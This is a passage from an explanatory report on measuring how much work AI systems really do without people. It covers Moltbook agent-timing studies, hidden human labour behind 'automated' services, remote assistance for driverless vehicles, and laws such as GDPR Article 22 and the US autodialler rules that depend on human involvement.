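The AI probably made close to 100% of the shop's pricing decisions without human review, but people did all the physical work. "Run by AI" was a fair description of the shop's management, but an investor would have been wrong to take it to mean that the business needed no staff.

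In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models took over, a second agent acted as chief executive and the project expanded to New York and London. The business did better, but people still stocked the machines and had to help the agents out of difficulties with customers. The second kind of help matters more for measurement, because a person who settles a customer dispute replaces one of the agent's decisions, while restocking does not. A list of who does which tasks needs to count these interventions, which are easy to forget when everything else has gone smoothly.

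### Telling agents from people on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network only for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Its agents seemed to found a religion, discuss their own consciousness and publish manifestos against humanity, which attracted worldwide press coverage. Security researchers at Wiz then found its database unprotected. About 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents it claimed to have, or about 88 per account, and people could post as any agent.

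A post looks the same whether the agent produced it unprompted or its owner told it what to write. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two by timing. Moltbook's agents run on software called OpenClaw, which wakes them at set intervals to check the site. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals, and that a person stepping in would break the rhythm. For every account with at least five posts, Li took the gaps between posts and calculated their coefficient of variation:

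CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

An account that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of zero for the time between its posts. Li classed accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as ambiguous. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify over fourteen days, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were ambiguous. The other 82% of all accounts had too few posts to classify.

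Li also looked for the first account to post on each of six viral themes. None of these accounts had a clearly autonomous pattern, and Li concludes that people were behind most of what made headlines.

The main weakness is that an agent can post irregularly without human help. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that check Moltbook every 30 minutes and may or may not post each time. If an agent posts at random after a fraction *p* of its checks, its long-run CoV is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts after one check in ten would have a CoV of about 0.95, nearly in the human-influenced range, with no human involved. To score below 0.5, it would have to post after more than three-quarters of its checks.

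*Autoreflection* (2026), a study of individual Moltbook agents, lists more mundane causes of irregular posting. An agent may reply to a mention, hit a usage limit or stop because its owner's laptop has shut down. An agent that posts every four hours for two weeks, except for a single 48-hour gap, has a CoV of 1.1, which is enough to put it in the human-influenced group. Moltbook went offline for about two days during the study, so any calculation that included that gap would have put regular agents in that group too.

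The method can also miss human involvement. If an owner prompts one extra post in a day of four-hourly posts, the CoV rises only to about a third, and the account still counts as autonomous. Li accepts that an owner could also imitate an agent's usual rhythm by prompting it on a schedule. Owners can also steer an agent without prompting it, because, as *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out, they write the files that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules. An owner who wants a manifesto against humanity can put that in the file and let the agent post it on schedule.

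Li had no accounts known to be steered or unsteered on which to test the method, and relied mainly on the Moltbook shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site came back, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation, but an early return shows that an owner was paying attention, not that the owner wrote the agent's posts. The paper also contradicts itself by attributing a later rise in regular accounts to scheduled agents resuming before their owners did. Two other possible signs of human influence, promotional language and the owner's Twitter profile, had no significant association with the timing scores. Li infers that these signs and the timing scores capture different aspects of human involvement, but the result would look the same if timing captured something other than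 human involvement.

The finding about viral themes is also weaker than it sounds. Li could use timing to classify the first account for only four of the six themes. Since 84.7% of all classified accounts were not autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous account about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). Li adds that the themes became less common after the shutdown, as expected if people had to restart them. But references to "my human", which Li attributes to suggestions in Moltbook's instructions, fell by a factor of 3.9, more than posts about religion, consciousness or cryptocurrency.

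People may well have been behind many of these posts, since they could easily post as agents, but the timing scores don't establish how many. *Autoreflection* describes the asymmetry: "Regularity can be dispositive; irregularity, only evidential." Even regular timing rules out only the possibility that someone prompted each post by hand.

Timing was more convincing evidence of bulk automation. Four accounts produced 32% of the comments Li collected, nearly all of them on 5 February, at an average of more than one a second. When several of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. No person typed those comments, but Li thinks one person operated all four accounts, although the comments varied more than Li would have expected from one operator.

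### Signs of hidden labour

Payroll and contractor invoices are the best place to start, because hidden workers are usually paid. These records can set an upper limit on how much of the work people did. Suppose an app's invoices show 32,000 hours of contract work in a month, and completing a purchase by hand takes five minutes. The contractors could have completed at most 384,000 purchases, which is enough to cover all of them if the app handled 300,000 but less than 10% if it handled four million. The limit depends on the time per purchase. At one minute each, the contractors could have completed up to 48% of the four million.

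An auditor can't tell from invoices what the hours were for. The same contractor might complete live orders in the morning and label old ones in the afternoon, and a company that wants to hide the live work could describe it all as labelling. Invoices also leave out a supplier's staff. An auditor who went through Presto's payroll would have missed anyone supporting the Hi Auto system.

Response times are useful evidence when the service is faster than a person could be. If an app completes purchases in ten seconds, even on unfamiliar websites, people probably aren't filling in the forms. A slow response is much weaker evidence of human work, because software also waits for slow websites and queues requests when it is busy. A fairly quick response doesn't rule people out, since Presto's workers entered orders while customers sat in their cars.

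Measuring delays during a sudden surge in orders can help reveal hidden human labour. If orders triple, a team of fixed size falls behind, while software with spare computing capacity doesn't. The test orders must come from accounts the company can't recognise, or workers may rush them through, as Nate's workers allegedly did with investors' orders.

Service that slows at night, at shift changes or on public holidays in the workers' country can reveal hidden human labour. The operators' nine-to-six schedule was a similar sign in the espionage campaign that used Claude. Delay per order is a better measure than the number of orders, because customers also sleep and take holidays. A call centre that runs three shifts may show no pattern. A fully automatic agent on a laptop will seem to keep office hours if its owner shuts the laptop every evening.

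Cost per transaction is harder to disguise over a long period. If a contractor earns $6 an hour and takes five minutes per purchase, each purchase costs 50 cents in wages. A company whose costs stay near 50 cents per purchase as its volume grows tenfold may well be hiring people to keep up. But companies also pay for AI by use, so a system that makes many calls to an expensive model can produce the same flat cost. A falling cost per purchase is no more conclusive, because a company can record contractors' wages as research spending on the grounds that they are training the AI. Its cost per purchase will then look as low as software's.

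An investigator needs records of individual orders, or people who know how the work was done, to find out whether a person acted before or after a particular decision. The most direct evidence in both SEC cases was internal messages, from an employee about Nate's automation rate and from executives about who was processing Presto's orders. An outsider who finds a suspicious pattern in costs or delays has grounds to ask for internal records. Nate had a restricted dashboard, so it may be best to ask first whether the company already measures its own automation rate.

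## Remote human help for driverless vehicles

People whom passengers never see also help driverless cars and trucks, but the companies that run these vehicles admit it, unlike Nate and Presto. When a vehicle meets something it can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a request to a remote assistant, a person in an operations centre who gives it information or advice. In February and March 2026, seven American companies described this work in letters to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating it, but none would say how often remote assistants help.

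### From request to answer

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, compares its remote assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The assistants can suggest what a truck should do but can't steer or brake it, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). If nobody answers a request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

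Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, gives more detail in its own letter. Its cars, which it classes as level 4 on the SAE scale, get help in four steps:

1. The car's software finds a situation ambiguous and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed alone.
2. The request goes to a free assistant with the right certification for that kind of question.
3. The assistant answers, on average within seconds. Meanwhile the car keeps driving itself, and in the "vast majority" of cases it resolves the question before an answer arrives.
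4. If an answer does arrive in time, the software uses or rejects it, and the assistant returns to the pool.

Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether the car is clean. Others are for a path around an obstacle. Motional's cars typically stop or slow right down and send a proposed plan to an assistant, who can look through the outside cameras. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area. Zoox's assistants can see and hear what the car does, as well as see its planned next move. This makes them better placed to do a substantive review than a refund clerk who reads only an agent's summary, though they have only a few seconds.

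All seven companies say their vehicles can ignore dangerous advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter that route. The software checks advice against what the car's sensors detect, so this protection should work best against dangers the sensors can recognise.

### Advice and remote driving

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's 2026 rules for testing driverless vehicles, distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers. A remote assistant provides information, advice or revised goals, while a remote driver performs at least part of the driving in real time, such as steering or braking. Remote drivers need an individual permit. The state dropped a plan to require one for assistants because they don't drive, according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

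Waymo told Markey that it had never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets a specially trained assistant move a stopped car off a fast road by making it creep forward at 2 mph with its wheels at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

Tesla's letter describes wider powers for its assistants, who can change a car's path and nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed. As a last resort, they can take direct control of a stationary car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this is rare and saves waiting for someone to come and move a car that has stopped in a bad place.

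These powers overlap more than their labels suggest. Tesla lists the nudge as an ordinary command rather than as remote driving, and Waymo's tool does much the same thing. In its questions to the companies, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) noted that specific directives can be hard to tell apart from operating the vehicle. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and, according to Waymo, confirmed that its remote assistance followed the industry's best practice. That is useful evidence about the kind of help people give, but not about how much they give.

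Network delays also matter more for remote driving than for remote advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Markey's office on the companies' replies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Companies reported one-way delays of 100 to at least 300 milliseconds for remote assistance. Waymo's median was 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from the Philippines, where about half of its assistants work. That extra tenth of a second is small compared with the seconds an assistant takes to give advice.

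Those seconds also limit what assistants can do. Waymo says its requests aren't meant to help avoid collisions, and a car about to hit something couldn't wait for an answer. Assistants have more influence over slower decisions, such as whether to drive past a stationary bus.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to wait, and the car stopped. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings,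 *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Markey's office thinks the incident casts doubt on the claim that vehicles ignore dangerous advice, and it does suggest a weakness. A car can reject a path that runs into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. But the Austin car had requested help with something its software was uncertain about, so it presumably had little basis for rejecting the answer.

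The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also asks whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or received outdated images. Neither seems likely. Waymo's assistants who need only a local licence work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. The bus had been showing its signals since before the car stopped, so only an exceptionally long delay would have hidden them.

A log would record this as a single interaction with a one-word answer, yet that answer turned a lawful stop into an illegal manoeuvre. Other rare interventions matter because they help in an emergency. According to the NTSB, after a Waymo car hit a student on foot in Santa Monica, California, an assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. A count that gives these interventions the same weight as a check for litter is a poor measure of how much the cars depend on people.

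### Why the companies withheld their figures

Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026. One question asked how often vehicles invoked remote assistance, for example per mile or per trip, and what proportion of sessions led to human input that altered the driving plan. The companies' letters give these reasons for not answering:

- **Waymo** called the figures trade secrets that would show competitors its engineering progress and plans for growth. It also argued that the raw number of requests isn't material, because the car resolves most of them itself.
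- **May Mobility** called them confidential too, and added that the rate keeps changing and that companies have no standard way to measure it, so publishing it could mislead.
- **Tesla** left the question out of its reply and said that some of Markey's inquiries would reveal trade secrets.
- **Nuro** said that specific details could create security vulnerabilities, compromise privacy or disclose proprietary information.
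- **Aurora** said only that the frequency "varies", and described its operational details as proprietary.
- **Motional and Zoox** gave neither a rate nor a specific reason for withholding it.

May Mobility has a point about comparing companies. If one company's cars request help at every doubtful junction and another's only when they are stuck, the more cautious cars will have the higher rate. But a company can publish its definition along with its rate. Waymo is also right that the raw number of requests overstates how much people do, which is a good reason to answer the other half of Markey's question, about sessions that altered the driving plan.

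The claim of commercial harm is harder to dismiss, since rivals could tell from a company's rate of requests how mature its software is. That risk would justify giving the figure to a regulator in confidence. Nuro's security argument is weaker, at least for this question, because it is hard to see how an attacker could use an average number of requests per mile.

Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with only about 6% by March 2026. The need for help could have fallen dramatically or not at all, because the percentages fit both cases. If Motional had 100 interactions over a given distance in 2022, ten of them didn't involve obstacles. If that number stayed at ten, the total over the same distance would now be about 11. But if the total is still 100, other kinds of interaction have risen from ten to 94.

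Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and said he was working on legislation, Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### What staffing levels reveal

Without a count of interventions, the number of assistants is the next best evidence. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. Each week, the fleet provided over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles.

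The same figures limit how much time assistants can spend on each ride:

70 assistants × 168 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 400,000 rides ≈ 1.8 minutes per ride

The time assistants spend helping must be lower, because they spend some of their time on duty waiting for requests, and the 70 include the team that deals with crashes and towing.

This rules out people secretly driving all the cars, or watching each one continuously. But the ratio of 43 overstates how many cars each assistant has on the road at once, because many are parked or charging. If the cars average 15 mph while driving, four million miles takes about 267,000 hours, so around 1,600 cars are moving at any given time on average. That is about 23 per assistant, which is still far too many for one person to supervise closely.

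The number of times people intervene per ride could vary widely within the limit of 1.8 minutes. If assistants spend half of their duty time answering requests and each answer takes 15 seconds, they give about 3.5 answers per ride. If they spend a quarter of it answering and each answer takes two minutes, they give about 0.2. Waymo says that interactions typically last only seconds, which makes the shorter answer time more plausible, but it hasn't published how busy its assistants are.

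Staffing levels are no better a guide to how much the human help matters. The assistant in Austin needed only a moment to send the car past the school bus, while someone arranging a tow might spend an hour without affecting any driving decision. Trends in staffing can mislead too. If Waymo doubled its fleet without hiring anyone, each car might need less help, or the assistants might be answering faster and waiting less between requests.

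### California's disengagement reports

California came closer than most places to requiring a public count of human interventions. From 2014, companies testing self-driving vehicles there had to report *disengagements* every year. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined these as deactivations of the self-driving mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. The rule also covered driverless test vehicles when safety required someone to deactivate the system.

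The reports released in February 2026 covered more than nine million test miles. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) warns that they weren't designed for comparing companies. Companies test in different conditions, and one disengagement every 10,000 miles is more impressive in a crowded city centre than on quiet suburban roads. Companies also had to judge when safety had required a takeover. One that told its drivers to take over at the first doubt could report more disengagements than a less careful company with worse software.

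The reports also left out vehicles operating under deployment permits, which companies need before they can charge for rides. A company's figures could therefore omit its most important operations.

Even a perfect count of disengagements would miss most remote assistance, because a car that receives advice stays in self-driving mode. This may explain a discrepancy that Markey's office raised in its February letter. The letter cited a 2021 Reuters article in which a former Waymo remote operator reportedly described having to "disengage" the system and intervene around 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements in all of 2020, over more than 600,000 miles.

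One person can hardly have had more reportable disengagements in a day than the company had in a year, unless the reports were very wrong. The operator was more likely counting all interventions, including answers to questions that the rule didn't cover. The operator may also have helped cars outside California, or worked in a different year. The word "disengage" is evidence against the first explanation, but someone who isn't using the regulation's definition might use it for any intervention. Markey's office considers the matter unexplained, and the public figures aren't enough to resolve it.

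California has since abolished these reports. The California DMV accepted the industry's argument that many disengagements were routine and had little to do with safety. The new rules, announced in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), instead require monthly reports, starting 120 days after the rules take effect. When a test driver is present, companies must report takeovers in response to a failure that stops the system from driving reliably. For driverless vehicles, they must report *immobilisations*, in which a vehicle stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve or drive it.

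The new measures may well be better for tracking failures, but they are a poor guide to human involvement. If a car stops in traffic and a remote assistant's advice gets it moving again, that generally doesn't count as an immobilisation, because nobody had to retrieve or drive the car. As remote help gets better at resolving these stops, less of it appears in the reports. The California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* records whether anyone tried remote assistance and whether an assistant's command moved the vehicle, but only for vehicles already reported as immobilised.

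Companies must also describe their remote assistance when they apply for a driverless testing permit, including what triggers a request, how quickly people respond and the average and maximum network delays. The California DMV doesn't require a count of requests or answers in the application or the monthly reports.

### The figures that would settle the question

Four figures would show how much a fleet depends on remote assistants:

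- the number of requests per mile, separated by type
- the share of requests that a person answered before the car resolved them
- the share of requests in which the answer changed what the car did
- what happened when no help came

Suppose a company's cars drive a million miles and send 50,000 requests for help. People answer 10,000 of them in time, and 3,000 of those answers change what the car does. A critic could accurately report one request every 20 miles, and the company could accurately report that people changed the driving only once every 333 miles. If the average ride accounts for ten miles, including empty driving, as it does at Waymo, people changed the car's behaviour on at most 3% of rides.

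For the third figure, companies should count an answer as a change if the car would otherwise have waited, stopped or taken a different path. An assistant's approval of the car's own plan can count, even though the plan stays the same, because the car might not have moved without it.

Waymo could probably calculate the first three figures already, because it keeps detailed records of request rates by city and time of day and logs every interaction. It also measures whether assistants' answers are correct, so it could publish an error rate with those figures.

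The fourth figure would show whether people are necessary or merely convenient. Lost connections provide some evidence, because they leave a car without an answer it asked for. If the car carries on safely, the assistant was a backup. If it pulls over, the company needs assistants to complete rides but perhaps not to keep them safe. If it blocks a traffic lane, other road users depend on the assistants as well. Lost connections may be too rare to cover the most dangerous situations, so companies would also have to withhold answers in simulations or on closed tracks.

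## Laws that apply only when a human is, or is not, involved

Many laws, including California's permit rule for remote drivers, depend on how much a person did. A lender may owe a refused borrower an explanation only if software made the decision, and a telemarketer may owe damages only if a machine dialled the number. The operator is usually the first to describe its own process, and it has a financial incentive to choose the description that avoids these obligations.

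Most of these laws cover only certain decisions. For example, European data protection rules on automated decisions apply only when the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. An $80 refund for a kettle almost certainly doesn't, so the shop's agent could lawfully settle every such claim without human review. Closing a customer's account over suspected fraud is more likely to have such an effect.

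### "Solely automated" decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company doesn't need an exception if it can say a person made the decision.

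European regulators' guidance, which the Dutch regulator cites in its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), warns that a company "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Irish Data Protection Commission's summary for the public, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, is less strict. It describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention", which, read literally, would exclude any decision that involved even a single click by a person.

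In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, SCHUFA declined to explain in detail how it had calculated that person's score, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the borrower might get an explanation from neither company, because SCHUFA would say it had decided nothing and the lender couldn't explain the score.

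The ruling changes which decisions are counted. Suppose a bank's clerks sign 1,000 loan refusals, all of which follow the score. The share of decisions without human review is zero if the refusal is the decision and nominal review counts, but 100% if the score is the decision. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually decisive by itself. But a lender can draw strongly on a score without treating it as the only factor. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, which is better evidence of the score's influence than the customers' own descriptions.

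That April, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had looked more closely at the people in the process. Uber had shut several drivers out of its app for suspected fraud, and said that two members of its risk team had to agree before it did so. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court didn't, because Uber hadn't shown that its staff's role was much more than symbolic. Uber hadn't explained what qualifications or knowledge those employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before shutting them out. In a companion case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court also treated fraud scores and automatic deductions from drivers' pay as automated decisions.

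Uber's staff may have examined every file carefully, but under the ruling the company had to prove it, and two approvals per case weren't enough proof. An operator that expects to face the same burden of proof has a reason to keep better evidence than a list of reviewers' names.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new provisions apply from 5 February 2026 and turn a general ban with exceptions into general permission with safeguards. A company that makes significant decisions by software alone must tell people about them and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter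 restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

This should weaken the incentive to pretend that people are involved, because a company can now admit that they aren't and still operate lawfully. Some incentive remains, since safeguards cost money and a company with meaningful human involvement doesn't have to provide them.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the test in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person involved should:

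- review the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria are close to the definition of substantive review, although they mention time only indirectly. The ICO also applies them to every individual decision. Spot checks aren't sufficient, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either, since that happens long before the system decides anything about a particular person. A company that followed this guidance would record almost exactly what the formula for the unreviewed share requires.

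The ICO excludes rules that leave no judgement to the software. If a business decides which payment cards it takes and its system rejects the others, a person has made that decision. By the same reasoning, the shop's refunds for parcels that are 30 days late would be the manager's decisions. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement, so the test could change without a new Act.

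The Act uses a much looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if a clerk could have rejected it, even if the clerk read nothing. The police can skip the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, if a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable afterwards. Human involvement under the Act can therefore mean substantive review before a decision, substantive review after it, or only the chance to object, depending on who is deciding.

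### What employers called decision support

The ICO studied 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most believed that their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*.

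In a case study from the ICO, a tool labels each job applicant red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review all the scores but concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked on each one.

Suppose 400 people apply, of whom 40 are rated green, 100 amber and 260 red, and the manager properly reads all the green applications and half of the amber ones. If only substantive review counts, the unreviewed share is 77.5% of all applicants but zero among those hired, since the manager read every successful application. The employer could truthfully say that a person carefully chose everyone it hired, but not that a person considered everyone it rejected.

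These findings cast doubt on a figure that the ICO uses elsewhere. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), which assesses the draft guidance's likely effects, cites a government survey in which 1% of UK businesses handling digitised data, and 10% of the largest businesses, said they used automated decision-making in 2024. It notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead, and infers that true prevalence is low because those systems keep some human involvement. But the employers in the recruitment study used the same label, mostly wrongly, so the 1% may reflect how businesses describe their systems more than how they use them. The study's thirty employers are too few to correct the national figure, and recruitment may be an unusually bad case because managers face so many applications.

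In 2019 the ICO took the view that a decision can count as solely automated if the human reviewer routinely agrees with the system, as Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) explains. Routine agreement is a useful warning sign, but an accurate system also produces it. The blog post's more helpful advice is to give reviewers a sense of how often the system is wrong and to make sure that nobody penalises them for overriding it.

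### What a reviewer must do in California

California's privacy regulator proposed broader definitions before settling on one that depends on human involvement. Its 2023 draft covered technology that facilitated human decisions even "in part". The campaign group Consumer Watchdog welcomed this in *CA Privacy Agency Rolls Out Preliminary AI Regs*, because businesses couldn't avoid the rules by having a person approve decisions without scrutiny. By late 2024 the proposal covered only technology that replaced people or was a "key factor" in their decisions, according to National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November*. The business lobby CalChamber (2025) wanted to narrow the rules further, so that people could opt out only of significant decisions made without human involvement.

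The final rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, as Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes them. A business substantially replaces people when it uses the output to decide without human involvement. For a review to count as human involvement, according to the software company Syrenis, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to National Law Review.

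Human review takes a decision outside the rules only if the reviewer meets all three conditions. Suppose a lender's software recommends refusing a loan. An employee who understands the score and can overrule it, but reads nothing else, fails the second condition if a payslip in the file is relevant. A trainee who reads everything but can't overrule the software fails the third. In both cases, the approval log would look the same as for someone who met all three conditions.

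Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope* (2025) describes an exemption from some consumer rights for businesses that let customers appeal an automated decision to a person who can interpret the output and change the result. An appeal can help the customer, but it doesn't reduce the share of decisions that take effect without human review, because it comes after the decision has taken effect. Customers who don't appeal get no human review.

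The California Privacy Protection Agency also dropped draft language that would have had businesses consider in their risk assessments how much human involvement a system needs. Its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) records the deletion. Businesses must still know whether a person was involved.

### Amazon's two accounts of one system

Senate Bill 947, a separate California law signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers, as reported in Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). An employer who relies "primarily" on such a system must have a human corroborate the decision. The law applies from July 2027.

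According to the employment lawyers at CDF Labor Law (2026), the reviewer must corroborate the system's output using the data behind it or other relevant information, such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, the employer may not act on it. Letting the reviewer use the underlying data alone could weaken the check considerably. If a warehouse scanner recorded a worker as idle while a conveyor belt was broken, a reviewer who checked only the scanner data would find that the worker was idle, and would learn about the belt only by asking someone. Employers also gain by describing the system as one factor among several, because the duty to corroborate applies only when they rely primarily on its output.

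Amazon gave differing descriptions of how it dismissed warehouse workers. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) recounts that in 2018 a lawyer for the company wrote to the US labour board about a worker dismissed from a Baltimore warehouse. The lawyer said Amazon's system generated warnings and terminations over productivity "without input from supervisors". When The Verge published the letter the following year, a spokesperson denied that employees lost their jobs through an automatic system, and the company said supervisors could override the process.

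Both statements could be true. If the system issues a dismissal unless a supervisor objects, supervisors are on the loop rather than in it, because they provide no input in most cases and can override any of them. But the labour board would hear about an impersonal process, which helps to show that no manager had a grudge against the worker, while the public would hear that a person can step in, which it prefers. Only a count of how often supervisors looked at a case before the dismissal would show which description was closer to the practice.

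### New York City's hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City employers who use certain automated tools to screen job applicants have had to commission an annual bias audit and tell candidates about the tool. The law, Local Law 144, covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion, as the city's consumer agency (DCWP) explained in *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023). Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

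The employer determines for itself whether this applies. If a recruiter gives 34% of the weight to the tool's score and 33% each to the CV and the interview, the tool is covered. Moving two points from the score to the interview would exempt the tool, though it would change the result for hardly any candidates. Most recruiters don't use explicit percentages, which makes it even harder to disprove a claim that the score wasn't the main criterion.

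The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The auditors found 17 potential breaches among 32 companies, where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations.

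Better enforcement would help with companies that publish a deficient audit or no notice, but less with a company that decides the law doesn't cover its tool and publishes nothing. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found bias audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. They couldn't call the rest non-compliant, because an employer with nothing on its website may use no tool, use one that falls outside the law's definition, or be breaking the law.

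### People employed to click

American telemarketers went beyond relabelling their systems by hiring people to make their calls count as human. A 1991 federal law forbids calling mobile phones with an autodialler unless the recipient has consented, and allows damages of $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the breach was wilful. Congress defined an autodialler as equipment that can store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and dial them. From 2003, the communications regulator instead emphasised whether the equipment could dial without human intervention.

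Debt collectors and sales companies then adopted systems with *clicker agents*. In one product, LiveVox's Human Call Initiator, the agent saw a number on the screen and clicked to launch the call, but never spoke to the person who answered. The software passed the call to a different employee. If a clicker earned $15 an hour and launched 600 calls an hour, each click would cost 2.5 cents and might save the company $500.

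Several trial courts accepted that these systems weren't autodiallers, including in *Pozo v. Stellar Recovery* (2016) and *Smith v. Stellar Recovery* (2017). The federal appeals court for the south-eastern states agreed in *Glasser v. Hilton Grand Vacations* (2020), about a system for selling timeshares. This reading was defensible because someone had to start every call, which limited how many the company could make, and clickers could wait until a colleague was free to talk.

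Other courts gave the click less weight. In *Marks v. Crunch San Diego* (2018), an appeals court on the west coast observed that every autodialler needs some human intervention, if only to switch it on. In *Duran v. La Boom Disco* (2020), the appeals court in New York held that clicking "send" on a batch of text messages was more like flipping a switch than dialling a number. The courts disagreed partly because the facts differed, since Hilton's employees clicked once per call and La Boom, a nightclub, clicked once per batch. But an employee who launches hundreds of calls an hour isn't judging whether each person should get one. If the decision being measured is whether to call, the share of unreviewed decisions could be zero if nominal review counts as review and close to 100% if it doesn't.

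In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court ended most of the argument over human involvement by ruling that equipment is an autodialler under federal law only if it uses a number generator to store or produce the numbers. A company that calls a stored list of its own customers therefore generally isn't using an autodialler, whether or not a person clicks to place each call. The court declined to take on a "difficult line-drawing exercise around how much automation is too much". The ruling removed most of the reason under federal law to have people click, but state laws can restore it. Florida passed a law in 2021 on automated systems for the "selection or dialing" of numbers, and in 2023 changed "or" to "and". The law now applies only if both steps are automated, so companies again have a reason to have a person handle one of them.

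### Intervention, declaration and schedule

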